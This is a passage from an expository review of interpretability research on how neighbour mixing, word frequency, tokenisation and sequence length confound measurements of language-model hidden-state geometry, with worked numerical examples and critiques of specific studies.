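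mixed(i) = e(i) + the average of e(j) over all neighbours j of word i.

PCA of the random vectors showed a shapeless cloud, while PCA of the mixed vectors showed a clear 4 by 4 grid.

Three words on a line, A–B–C, are enough to see why. Suppose their vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular, so that every pair has a cosine of 0. Mixing gives

A′ = A + B, B′ = B + (A + C)/2, C′ = C + B.

The dot product of A′ and B′ is 1/2 + 1 = 1.5, and their lengths are √2 and √1.5, so their cosine is 1.5/√3, or 0.87. The dot product of A′ and C′ is 1, because they share only B, and both have length √2, so their cosine is 0.50. Neighbours are now more similar to each other than A′ is to C′. B′ is also halfway between A′ and C′, so three points that formed an equilateral triangle now lie on a straight line in the right order.

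If the 16 vectors on the 4 by 4 grid are perpendicular, one round of mixing gives two neighbouring words in the central square a cosine of 0.40 and two diagonally opposite ones 0.10. Words three or more steps apart stay at 0 because their mixed vectors have no original vector in common. PCA recovers the layout because mixing cancels differences between neighbours more than differences across the whole grid. For example, if one dimension has the values 1, −1 and 1 for a line of three words A, B and C, mixing turns all three values into 0. If the values fall steadily along the line, as in 1, 0 and −1, mixing leaves them unchanged.

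Arditi also looked for mixing in individual hidden states from Llama. Hidden states for the same word clustered by the word before it. When "math" followed "plane" or "egg", for instance, its hidden state tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the preceding word.

### The late appearance of the grid

Arditi admits that the formula, which adds a plain copy of the previous vector, simplifies what the model does. A real attention head first multiplies that vector by a matrix that keeps only a limited number of dimensions and may transform them, and the model repeats such steps over many layers. Arditi also tested only the 4 by 4 grid.

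A more serious problem is that the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, although previous-token heads work from the start of a text. A class mean over the last 50 tokens includes no more predecessors at token 1,400 than at token 200, so a single round of mixing does not explain why the grid would keep getting clearer.

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) give a fuller explanation in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, which Arditi suggests may fill this gap. They analyse a simplified transformer in which each word attends to the first token and to earlier occurrences of itself, of its neighbours and of all words. They prove that as the text grows, each word's hidden states at a given layer converge to one vector, wherever the word occurs. Each layer then averages each word's vector with those of its neighbours. Over many layers, this averaging suppresses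 patterns in which neighbours differ and leaves the smooth ones that appear as a map under PCA. The grid would then appear late because the vectors need a long text to converge.

The predicted layout closely matched the PCA plot from Llama 3.1 8B, including the slightly squeezed edges of the grid. Yang and colleagues argue that the averaging produces both the map and the falling energy, and they reject the idea that the model forms the map by minimising energy. Their theory assumes the attention pattern instead of deriving it, though the assumed types of connection account for over 70% of attention in the real model. The theory also does not identify which heads do the averaging. Attending to earlier occurrences of a word's neighbours is a general form of what induction heads do, but the grid remained when Arditi removed the 32 strongest induction heads.

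### Two graphs in one text

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying alone cannot explain their results. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of 16 words, in stretches of 100 tokens, and varied the ring's share. Llama 3.1 8B needed more text to do well on the grid when more of the text came from the ring. This seems a natural result of copying, however. A larger ring share leaves fewer grid steps to copy and, where the two graphs use the same words, adds ring neighbours that compete with the grid neighbours. The team's fitted curves also suggest that the model starts with a bias against the grid, which takes more bits to describe. Copying might also produce this bias, because the ring has 16 edges and the grid has 24, so a text of the same length repeats each ring edge more often.

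Their energy figures do not support the claim either. Kowalyshyn and colleagues divide the Dirichlet energy by the overall spread of the class means, so a lower value means neighbours are closer relative to that spread. They expected the energy to fall as the model learned the graph, but it rose from 0.785 with a short text to 0.828 with 1,400 tokens. The rise is smaller than the reported uncertainty of 0.076, so the safest reading is that the energy did not fall. The PCA plot can still show a ring because it uses only two dimensions, while the energy uses all of them.

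The paper treats low energy as a sign of something beyond word co-occurrence, but neighbour mixing also lowers energy. Random vectors on a 16-word ring have a normalised energy of about 1.07. One round of mixing with Arditi's formula reduces it to 0.40, well below any value the team measured.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues' main argument from geometry uses texts based half on a grid graph and half on a ring graph, with the same 16 words in both. PCA showed the two graphs in perpendicular subspaces. They argue that copying would instead produce a single blend of the two.

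A blend can contain two separable structures, however. Take four words with perpendicular vectors of length 1. In 60% of a text, A stands next to B and C next to D. In the other 40%, A stands next to C and B next to D. Neighbour mixing then gives A′ = A + 0.6B + 0.4C, and likewise for the others. PCA places the four words at these coordinates:

| Word | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
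| A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| C | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| D | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The first component shows only the pairs from the larger part of the text (A with B, C with D), and the second shows only those from the smaller part. The two are perpendicular because principal components always are. A grid and a ring that arrange the same words independently would not separate as neatly, but the example shows that blending can still produce two structures. Applying the mixing formula to the team's own mixed walks would test this directly, but the paper does not include that test.

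Park and colleagues had already found two structures when they arranged the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The first two principal components showed the usual weekly cycle, and the next two showed the scrambled ring. Mixing could also produce this result, because it adds the vectors of neighbouring tokens to vectors that already have the weekly order from training.

### Patching and steering between graphs

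Kowalyshyn and colleagues also intervened on the model with activation patching. They paired grid prompts with ring prompts that ended in the same word. They ran one prompt, saved the hidden state of its last token at some layer, and replaced the corresponding state in the other run with it. They scored how far the predictions moved towards the graph of the first prompt, from 0 for no movement to 1 for a complete switch. The score was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. The last score is unsurprising because only one layer remains and the hidden state already contains most of the prediction.

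To rule out copying, the team looked separately at edges that never occurred in the prompt receiving the patch. In late layers, patching also favoured neighbours joined by these edges. But the patched-in hidden state came from the other prompt, a 1,400-token walk on the graph that contains those edges. That walk almost certainly included all of them many times, so a model that only copied would pass the same test.

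A stricter test would use steps that appear nowhere earlier in the input. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) comes closer to this. Its walks run over hidden locations, and at each step the model sees one of several words that belong to the current location. The test walks are five words long, and no four-word part of them appears earlier in the text. This prevents the model from copying long strings, but it does not by itself exclude repeated pairs of words, which are all that an induction head needs.

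Kowalyshyn and colleagues steered the model with the difference between the mean last-token activations of 1,000 grid prompts and 1,000 ring prompts. Adding five times this vector to new ring prompts moved the predictions 45% of the way towards the grid. A random vector of the same length moved them 2%, and a vector computed after shuffling the grid and ring labels moved them less than 1%. These controls show that the effect depends on the vector's direction, not only its size. They don't show what the direction represents, because grid and ring prompts also differ in which words have followed which. The team acknowledges that the effect on individual unseen edges was much weaker.

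Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inferred structure operate together. That may be true, but none of their tests requires more than copying.

### Whether the model uses the map

Later layers could still use a map that arises from neighbour mixing. Park and colleagues tested this by changing the first two principal components of the last token's hidden state to match those of another word on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, against 17% without the change and 16% with a random vector. They describe the method as rudimentary and conclude that the components have some causal role.

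Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, repeated the grid experiment and deleted the subspace that holds the map. This subspace varied slightly between walks, so Ransome combined the top two components from ten runs into one three-dimensional subspace. Deleting it lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while accuracy was 89.7% after deleting a random three-dimensional subspace.

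Ransome also combined this deletion with removing what the post calls copy heads, whose accuracy figures match Arditi's for previous-token heads. Removing the top 32 of these heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and deleting the subspace as well reduced it to 20%, close to chance. Ransome concludes that the map is part of how these heads help the model predict, not just a byproduct.

The random subspace is a weak control, though. Three random dimensions out of 4,096 contain on average less than 0.1% of a vector's squared length, so deleting them changes almost nothing. The map's subspace holds the largest differences among the 16 words, so deleting it may also make the words harder to distinguish, and an induction head uses a word's identity to find its earlier occurrences. Park's intervention has the same ambiguity, because giving one word the coordinates of another may simply make the model process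 the first word as the second. A fairer control would delete other dimensions along which the 16 words differ about as much.

Ransome's other results favour neighbour mixing. The map lay in nearly the same subspace from one walk to the next when the words kept their places on the grid, but the subspaces barely overlapped when the same words changed places. Mixing would produce this difference because moving the words changes which neighbours contribute to each word's average.

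If the model had a general map, it should also be able to use it for other tasks. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found that four open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families mostly could not. The models reliably predicted valid steps when continuing a walk directly. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer, although their hidden states reflected the graph about equally well in both cases. A plausible reason is that the models rely on induction. After the formatting tokens, the last token is no longer a word from the walk, so an induction head has no recent word to match.

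In a harder task, the models saw a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as pairs in which the second word lies two rows below the first, and had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4 by 4 grid, they managed about 40%. Even that accuracy may not require a map, because the six examples and the new word use up 13 of the 16 words, so picking any unused word would be right a third of the time. When the prompt included the coordinates of every word, some models scored above 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Lepori and colleagues call the learned representations largely "inert", meaning that researchers can decode them but the model does not use them for the task.

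Examples can partly change this. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, put up to 32 solved examples of a similar task before the question. Each example had its own walk and arrangement of words, so the model could not copy the answer. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families. A probe that identified neighbouring words worked equally well with and without the examples, and the Dirichlet energy hardly changed.

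The team then erased the subspace that the probe used and compared the damage with that from an equally large change in a random subspace, a stronger control than Ransome's. In three Qwen3 models, the extra damage from erasing the graph subspace was greater when the prompt included examples. This is the best evidence in the dispute that a model can use such a map. Matsutani and colleagues caution that the random subspaces do not control for other information the task needs, and that part of the improvement comes from shortcuts such as eliminating candidates. The probe did equally well with and without examples, so its score could not show how much the model relied on the map.

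### Neighbour effects in other experiments

Neighbour mixing can affect any study that averages a word's hidden states over texts in which related words appear next to each other. For example, if a researcher averages the hidden states for each month over texts that list the months in order, mixing alone would make adjacent months similar. The averages could then trace a smooth curve even if the model had started with unrelated vectors for the months. Listing the months in a new random order in each text would remove this effect, so any remaining curve could not come from the order of the prompt.

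A pattern that survives shuffling the prompt could still come from the order of words in the training data. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) examined the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens. An earlier study had found that the step from a general concept to a more specific one is nearly perpendicular to the general concept's vector. The same pattern appeared in vectors built only from a model of how often words occur together, but not when concepts were paired with the wrong parents. The paper concludes that the pattern need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchy. Shuffling a prompt cannot remove this influence of the training data, and for many questions it should not, because word co-occurrence is also one of the ways a model learns what words mean.

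## Word frequency and how words are split into tokens

How often a word occurred in the training data affects its vectors, even when its position and neighbours stay the same. Frequency also largely determines how many tokens a word becomes, because tokenisers keep common words whole and split rare ones. For example, a study that compares abstract with concrete words may really be measuring a difference in frequency, token count or both.

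### Why frequency changes the vectors

A few words make up a large part of any English text. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) report in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* that "the" or "a" was the next token in 7.5% of 50,000 Wikipedia passages.

Token frequency affects a model's input and output differently. On the input side, most models learn a token's embedding only from batches that contain the token. If "the" makes up 5% of the training text, a batch of two million tokens contains it about 100,000 times. A token that occurs once in ten million tokens appears in fewer than one batch in five, so the model learns its embedding from far fewer examples.

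The model has an output vector for each possible next token. A token's score, called a logit, is the dot product of that vector with the last hidden state. Because "the" is so often correct, a model can reduce its training error by giving "the" a fairly high logit everywhere. Hidden states may therefore contain a part that raises the logits of common words whatever the text is about.

### Frequency in BERT

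The best-known measurements come from BERT, an encoder that Google trained to fill in masked words and released in 2018. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) trained classifiers, which they called identity probes, to identify a word from its hidden state after seeing one example of each word. They divided 24,000 words among 24 probes, which were right 90% of the time overall. The error rate was 3% for words that occurred 100 to 1,000 times in BERT's training data and 40% for words that occurred more than ten million times.

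Common words tend to have more senses, which could explain part of this gap. Words with more than ten dictionary senses had an error rate of 34%, compared with 4% for words with one sense.

Zhou and colleagues also took ten hidden states of the same word from different sentences and measured the radius of the smallest sphere that contained them. Across 500 words, this radius had a correlation of 0.63 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. The hidden states of rare words thus formed smaller, more easily recognised clusters than those of common words.

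Common words also appear in more varied sentences, which could explain the spread. To test this, the team put country names into identical sentences. The spheres for African countries were still 10–15% smaller than those for North American countries. In a similar test with random words, a classifier had to identify which of 30 sentences a hidden state came from. It failed 4.5% of the time for words with fewer than 1,000 occurrences, but less than 0.07% for words with more than 100,000. BERT's hidden states for common words therefore seem to contain more information about the surrounding sentence.

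Two points in a larger sphere can have a lower cosine. If the sphere's centre is at distance d from the origin and its radius is r, the lowest possible cosine is 1 − 2(r/d)². With d = 10, this is 0.92 for a radius of 2 and 0.68 for a radius of 4. A common word can therefore seem to change its meaning more between two sentences than a rare word does.

Comparison with human judgements showed a similar distortion. Zhou and colleagues used regression to convert cosines into predicted similarity ratings from 0 to 10. The predictions overestimated the similarity of "alcohol" and "chemistry", which had small spheres (5.8 predicted, 3.6 from people), and underestimated that of "eliminate" and "out", which had large ones (0.76 predicted, 4.4 from people). Overall, the error correlated modestly with sphere size (0.24 to 0.42, depending on how similar the words were) and less with frequency itself (0.10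 to 0.20).

Even so, the effect could mislead a study of bias. The average South American country name had a cosine of at least 0.7 with 31 other country names, compared with 5 for the average North American one. South American country names are also rarer in BERT's training data, so the difference may reflect word frequency rather than BERT treating South American countries as interchangeable.

### Frequency in newer models

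Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, tracked the input embeddings of several models through training, excluding the early phase. For each token, they measured the average distance between its embedding and that embedding's mean position. In Pythia and SmolLM2 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, this distance correlated at about −0.5 with log frequency, so the embeddings of common tokens tended to move less. Common tokens also tend to have shorter embeddings, which may account for some of the difference.

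In EuroBERT, a newer encoder, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger one. Bernas and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: EuroBERT learns by filling in missing words in text where half the words are masked, and its developers balanced the training data across languages.

This is compatible with the result from BERT, because Bernas and colleagues measured how one stored vector changes during training, while Zhou and colleagues measured how a trained model's hidden states vary between sentences. A common word can have a very stable embedding and still have hidden states that vary widely with context.

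*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) used RSA to track embeddings during training. Semantic and grammatical structure appeared early, while word frequency shaped the geometry throughout. The study's design cannot fully separate frequency from the other properties tested, a limitation stated in the paper.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, found a frequency effect while reconstructing texts from GPT-2's last-layer hidden states. Their method most often failed on tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. They explain that common function words lie in a crowded region of the embedding space, where many vectors are almost parallel. The method almost never failed on names, technical terms and other content words. This is stronger evidence of a frequency effect than the list of most frequent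 failures, because very common tokens would top that list even if every token were equally hard to recover.

Differences in frequency can also make one mechanism look like several. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuits that Pythia models use to copy a sequence of tokens. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that can perform a task largely by itself. They searched separately for tokens from four frequency bands and found different circuits, with larger ones for rare tokens.

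The differences did not reflect different computations, a pattern Bayat Makou and colleagues call "phantom specialization". Connections found for only one band also improved performance on the others, and a core shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Hidden states could also be swapped between bands. The researchers did not test for differences between individual token positions or between features within a component.

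### The dispute over outlier dimensions

Part of the frequency effect may come from outlier dimensions, which are single coordinates with extreme values for most inputs. One of these coordinates can largely determine the cosine similarity between two vectors, much as a shared template can.

Unlike a template, an outlier coordinate can also differ between groups of words. Suppose its value is 20 for common words and 5 for rare ones, and each word's other coordinates form a vector of length 10 that is perpendicular to every other word's. Two common words then have a cosine of 0.8, two rare words have 0.2, and a common and a rare word have 0.4. A similarity matrix would show blocks that depend only on frequency. Researchers have disagreed for several years about what causes these outlier coordinates.

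Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, traced outlier coordinates to position. In BERT, the same coordinate had the lowest value in 96.6% of hidden states. That coordinate also had an extreme value in BERT's position vector for the first token, but not in its other position vectors. They suggest that a normalisation step, which applies the same scaling to every token, then spreads the outlier to all tokens. Setting the outliers to zero brought the average cosine similarity between random words close to 0.

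They then trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, with and without position vectors, and only the version with position vectors developed outliers. But the version without them had a perplexity of 354, compared with 4.3 for the other, meaning it was about as uncertain as if choosing among 354 equally likely tokens. It may have lacked outliers because it had hardly learned to predict words in context.

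In *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) found no major outliers in multilingual BERT. Because this model also has position vectors, they concluded that position vectors cannot be the cause of outliers. Their result shows only that position vectors are not enough to produce outliers. Position vectors could still be necessary. Random words still had an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to 0.27, depending on the language, so removing outliers would not remove all anisotropy.

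Words of similar frequency also clustered together in multilingual BERT. Rare words were near the origin and common words far from it, the reverse of the pattern in English BERT. A frequency correction that works in one model may therefore fail in another.

Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, did find outliers in multilingual BERT. They used a different version of the model and averaged over whole sentences, which makes the usual test for outliers more sensitive. In the last layer, which Rajaee and Pilehvar had studied, no single coordinate contributed more than 0.03 to an average cosine of 0.61. In layer 8, with different texts, one coordinate contributed 0.39 of an average cosine of 0.73. The two studies may disagree partly because of the model version, the layer and the definition of an outlier. Hämmerl and colleagues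 draw no conclusion about position.

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found that the size of the values in BERT's and RoBERTa's outlier dimensions correlated with the frequency of the token being read, far more strongly than in other dimensions. The correlation was strongest in the middle layers for one of BERT's two outliers and in the early layers for the other.

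Position and frequency are hard to separate in BERT because every text begins with the same special token, making it both first and extremely common. The correlation with frequency remained when the team left out special tokens, so those tokens are not its only source. The team also found no outliers in a protein model and an audio model, each with only 30 to 40 kinds of token. This fits a frequency explanation, but the team did find outliers in an image model, which has no words.

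### Outliers that help predict common words

Macocco and colleagues studied eight GPT-type models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They looked for outlier dimensions in the last layer, which directly affects the prediction. Unlike the massive activations at the first token, these dimensions had extreme values for at least half of all inputs. Each model had between 4 and 38 of them, out of several thousand. The researchers set them to zero and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly and how many different tokens it predicted. The table shows five of the models.

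| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy with outliers | Accuracy without | Different tokens predicted with outliers | Different tokens without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

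Removing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In five of the eight models, including the first three in the table, the outlier dimensions raised the probability of common tokens. With only the outliers left, Pythia predicted just 195 different tokens, most often "the".

The outliers make common tokens more likely because those tokens' output vectors tend to have suitable values in the same dimensions. In Pythia, the outliers added about 5 to the logit of "the", even where the model correctly predicted "States". The other dimensions had to outweigh this almost constant addition. Early in training, Pythia already predicted common words too often but had almost no outliers. Outliers became numerous after 3,000 to 4,000 steps, and soon afterwards removing them began to reduce accuracy.

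Puccetti and colleagues found the opposite in BERT, which predicted common tokens more often after they removed its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain the difference. Also, one team measured the frequency of the token the model reads, while the other measured the frequency of the token it predicts. Outliers may therefore have several causes, and in three of the eight newer models they did not clearly favour common words.

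Where outlier dimensions help the model predict text, frequency is part of what the model computes, but it can still be a confound in a study of meaning. The constant part of these dimensions' values raises every cosine similarity but cancels in a difference of means. Some outliers also varied with the frequency of the predicted token. If prompts about politics tend to stop just before "the" and prompts about chemistry just before a technical term, these dimensions could separate the two groups regardless of what the model represents about their topics.

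### Agreement between models

Researchers also compare the geometry of different models, and some take agreement as a sign that models converge on a shared picture of the world. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that this agreement depends on word frequency. They ranked English words by frequency, divided them into overlapping groups of 500, and counted how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours were the same in two models. They compared language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and text-embedding models.

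Agreement was higher for common words and fell roughly linearly with 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency. The error in an average of n random samples is likewise proportional to 1/√n, so Bangachev and colleagues argue that models learn rare words less precisely. If they are right, the vector for a word that occurs once per million words has ten times as much noise as the vector for one that occurs 100 times per million.

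Token count could produce the same trend if words with equal token counts cluster together. But the trend remained when the team used only words that were single tokens in every model, and when they used only nouns. The trend was somewhat weaker between two language models than between a language model and an embedding model.

These checks do not rule out every alternative explanation. A group of 500 rare words may contain fewer close relatives of each word, so that word's nearest neighbours would be less clear in any model. Two models could then agree more about everyday words than about technical ones simply because everyday words are more common.

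### Why rare words have more tokens

A tokeniser has a limited vocabulary, made up mostly of strings that are common in its training text. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens and includes whole words that occurred more than roughly 10,000 times in its training data. Rarer words are split, so "intermission" becomes "inter" and "mission", and "bleach" becomes "b", "lea" and "ch". Zhou and colleagues found that 46 of 67 large British cities were single tokens in BERT, but only 2 of 92 Nigerian ones were. Comparing British with Nigerian cities would therefore also largely compare whole words with split ones.

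When a word is split into several tokens, researchers have to choose which token's hidden state to use. Zhou and colleagues used the first, and their probe had an error rate of 4% for split words and 17% for whole words. The first token works because BERT processes text in both directions, so the hidden state for "inter" can contain information about "mission". In a GPT-type model, a hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so if a tokeniser splits "intermission" and "interwar" after "inter", the first token has the same hidden state in both words when the preceding text is the same.

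The last token avoids this problem, but it comes later in the text for longer words. In a model without a start token, the last token also has a massive activation if the word stands alone and is a single token.

Averaging hidden states over a word's tokens can make unrelated words look more alike simply because they are split into more tokens. Suppose each token's hidden state has a part of length 10 that all tokens share and a part of length 10 of its own, with the tokens' own parts perpendicular to each other and to the shared part. Averaging k tokens leaves the shared part unchanged but shrinks the rest to 10/√k. Two words with k tokens each then have a cosine of k/(k + 1), which is 0.50 for one token and 0.75 for three. In practice, the own parts of tokens within a word are not perpendicular, so the effect would probably be smaller.

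Some studies keep only single-token words. *When More Becomes Less* (2026), for example, started with 261 nouns balanced for frequency and concreteness, and this filter left between 182 and 258, depending on the tokeniser. The filter removes differences in token count but not in frequency.

Frequency also matters when token counts are similar. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested models' grammar on sentences with common or rare words. The two versions had similar numbers of words, but the rare versions had more tokens. When the versions were matched for token count, every model still did worse on the rare ones, but the matching discarded many sentences and left a different set for each model.

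### How averaging over tokens can reverse a correlation

A study of number preferences shows that token count can change the sign of a result. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference, such as one for owls, by training on number lists written by another model with that preference. One proposed explanation is that certain animals and numbers are linked in the model's vocabulary.

Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, tested for such links between animals and numbers without any training. One prompt told a model that it loved an animal, and the test measured how likely the model then was to produce each number. Another prompt told the model that it loved a number, and the test measured how likely it was to produce the animal. If the links exist, the two scores should correlate across numbers. In Llama 3.1, where each number was a single token, the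 average correlation was 0.11 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.08 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

Qwen3 splits numbers into digits, so the score for a three-digit number has to combine three tokens. Velmurugan summed the digits' log probabilities and, for comparison, also averaged them. The table shows the correlations for two Qwen3 models.

| Numbers and scoring | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B |
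|---|---|---|
| Three-digit numbers only, sum | −0.050 | −0.048 |
| One to three digits, sum | −0.098 | −0.162 |
| One to three digits, average per token | +0.097 | +0.233 |
| One to three digits, average per token, after adjusting for length | −0.049 | −0.032 |

Averaging turned a negative correlation into a positive one because it changed how numbers of different lengths compared. Suppose a one-digit number has a log probability of −3, and the digits of a three-digit number have log probabilities of −3, −1 and −1. The three-digit number is less likely because its log probabilities sum to −5, but averaging them gives −1.67, which makes it seem more likely than the one-digit number.

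The overall covariance of two scores is their average covariance within each length plus the covariance of their averages across lengths. Suppose two short numbers have the score pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1), and two long ones have (5, 6) and (6, 5). The covariance within each length is −0.25. The averages, (1.5, 1.5) and (5.5, 5.5), have a covariance of 4. The total covariance is 3.75 and the overall correlation is 0.88, although the correlation within each length is −1.

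Qwen also differs from Llama in size, training and design, so Velmurugan does not conclude that splitting numbers removed the link found in Llama. The result concerns output probabilities, but differences between word groups can reverse a correlation between hidden-state measurements in the same way.

### A worked example: abstract and concrete words

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether abstract or concrete words form a tighter cluster. The token counts below for "intermission" and "bleach" are BERT's, and the other figures are invented.

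| Word | Type | Occurrences per million words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| truth | abstract | 100 | 1 |
| freedom | abstract | 80 | 1 |
| idea | abstract | 200 | 1 |
| intermission | abstract | 1 | 2 |
| house | concrete | 400 | 1 |
| ladle | concrete | 1 | 2 |
| bleach | concrete | 3 | 3 |
| colander | concrete | 1 | 3 |

Assume, as before, that meaning has no effect and that each token's activation has a shared part and a separate part, each of length 10. The researcher first averages the activations of each word's tokens, leaving out the model's start token. The average cosine is 0.54 among the abstract words and 0.66 among the concrete ones, so the concrete words seem to form the tighter cluster.

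The researcher then switches to the last token, in a model without a start token, and runs each word by itself. As in the earlier example of everyday and technical words, any two single-token words now have a cosine of almost 1. Three of the six abstract pairs consist of two single-token words, but none of the concrete pairs do. The average cosine is 0.50 for the abstract pairs and 0.25 for the concrete pairs, so the abstract words now seem to form the tighter cluster, but both this result and the previous one come entirely from token counts.

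Keeping only the single-token words would leave three abstract words and one concrete one. Every common word here is a single token and every rare one is split, so even a longer list with the same pattern would not show whether frequency or token count caused a difference between common and rare words. Separating the two effects requires rare single-token words or split common words, and split common words are scarce because tokenisers tend to keep common words whole.

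## Sequence length

The number of tokens in a text can change the geometry of its hidden states. Length is a confound for two reasons. First, it often differs between the groups that researchers compare, because hard problems get longer answers and an instruction to lie takes more words than a plain question. Second, many geometric measures depend on length by construction, so they would differ between a short and a long text even if the model processed both in the same way.

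### Measuring a path of hidden states

As a model writes, the hidden states of successive tokens at one layer form a path, or trajectory, through activation space. For a path of N steps through the states h₀, h₁, …, h_N, the usual measures are:

- Path length L is the sum of the distances between successive states.
- Net displacement Δ is the straight-line distance from h₀ to h_N.
- Directness D is Δ/L. It is 1 for a straight line and 0 for a path that ends where it began.
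- Curvature measures how sharply the path bends. One version is the angle between one step and the next. Another, Menger curvature, is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through three successive states.

For example, a path that goes 3 units east and then 4 units north has a length of 7, a displacement of 5, a directness of 0.71 and one turn of 90°.

A path can also follow one token through the layers. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) does this for each word of a text and reports L/Δ, the inverse of directness. These paths all have the same number of steps because the number of layers is fixed, whereas a path along a text has as many steps as the text has tokens.

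A random walk shows why this matters. Suppose each of the N steps has length 1 and a random direction, unrelated to the others. The path length is N. The squared displacement is the sum of the N squared step lengths, which is N, plus twice the dot product of every pair of different steps. Those dot products average zero, so the displacement is about √N, and

D ≈ √N/N = 1/√N.

Directness is therefore about 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. If a model solved easy problems in 100 steps and hard ones in 400, its path would look half as direct on the hard ones even if it reasoned the same way on both.

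Hidden states may not drift like this, because each one also reflects the current token. At the other extreme, they could be unrelated points scattered around a common centre. In a space with many dimensions, all pairs of such points are about the same distance apart, so the displacement from the first point to the last is about as long as a single step. Directness after N steps is then about 1/N, which is 0.01 for 100 steps and 0.0025 for 400.

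The sum of the turning angles depends on N, but their average doesn't. The average is about 90° for the random walk and about 120° for scattered points, because three equally distant points form an equilateral triangle, whose exterior angles are 120°. Sharp turns may therefore simply mean that successive states are nearly unrelated.

Biologists who track animals face the same problem. *Collective search in ants* measures the straightness of an ant's path over 20 steps of 2 mm, so the distance walked is always 40 mm and cannot affect the comparison.

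### Reasoning models on harder problems

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they usually write more when the problem is harder. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, asked whether the shape of the path the activations take also changes with difficulty, after accounting for length. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models from the same families (Qwen, Llama and Phi), at sizes from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Two of the reasoning models shared a baseline.

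The models attempted 500 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, 500 mathematics problems, and 500 satisfiability (SAT) puzzles, which ask whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The team estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it. These estimates correlated at 0.42 to 0.56 with existing measures of difficulty, such as contest ratings. Each model attempted each problem five times. The team saved every tenth hidden state from the text before the final answer, at five layers.

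To correct for length, they fitted a regression for each model and layer that predicted directness from nothing but the logarithm of the token count N:

D = β₀ + β₁ log N + residual.

They then computed the rank correlation between difficulty and the residual, which is positive if harder problems have more direct paths than their length predicts. Before the correction, the median correlation for the reasoning models on Codeforces was −0.73, so harder problems tended to have less direct paths. After it, the median was +0.41, and the correlation was positive for all six models. The table shows the corrected medians for all three domains.

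| Domain | Reasoning models | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| SAT puzzles | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Gjølbye and colleagues describe a reversal of sign in all three domains, but in mathematics the correction mostly removed the effect. The correlation went from −0.52 to +0.03 for the reasoning model QwQ-32B and from −0.52 to −0.26 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen baseline. On the SAT puzzles, reasoning and non-reasoning models both had positive correlations, so the two kinds differ clearly only on the programming problems.

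The programming result appeared at all five layers and within the first 10% of the text. It also held among correct solutions alone (+0.40), but was weaker among incorrect ones (+0.10). Difficulty was linearly decodable from the hidden states, but erasing that information left the correlation in one model unchanged to three decimal places. The shape of the path therefore does not seem to be a by-product of a direction that encodes difficulty.

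### How the choice of correction matters

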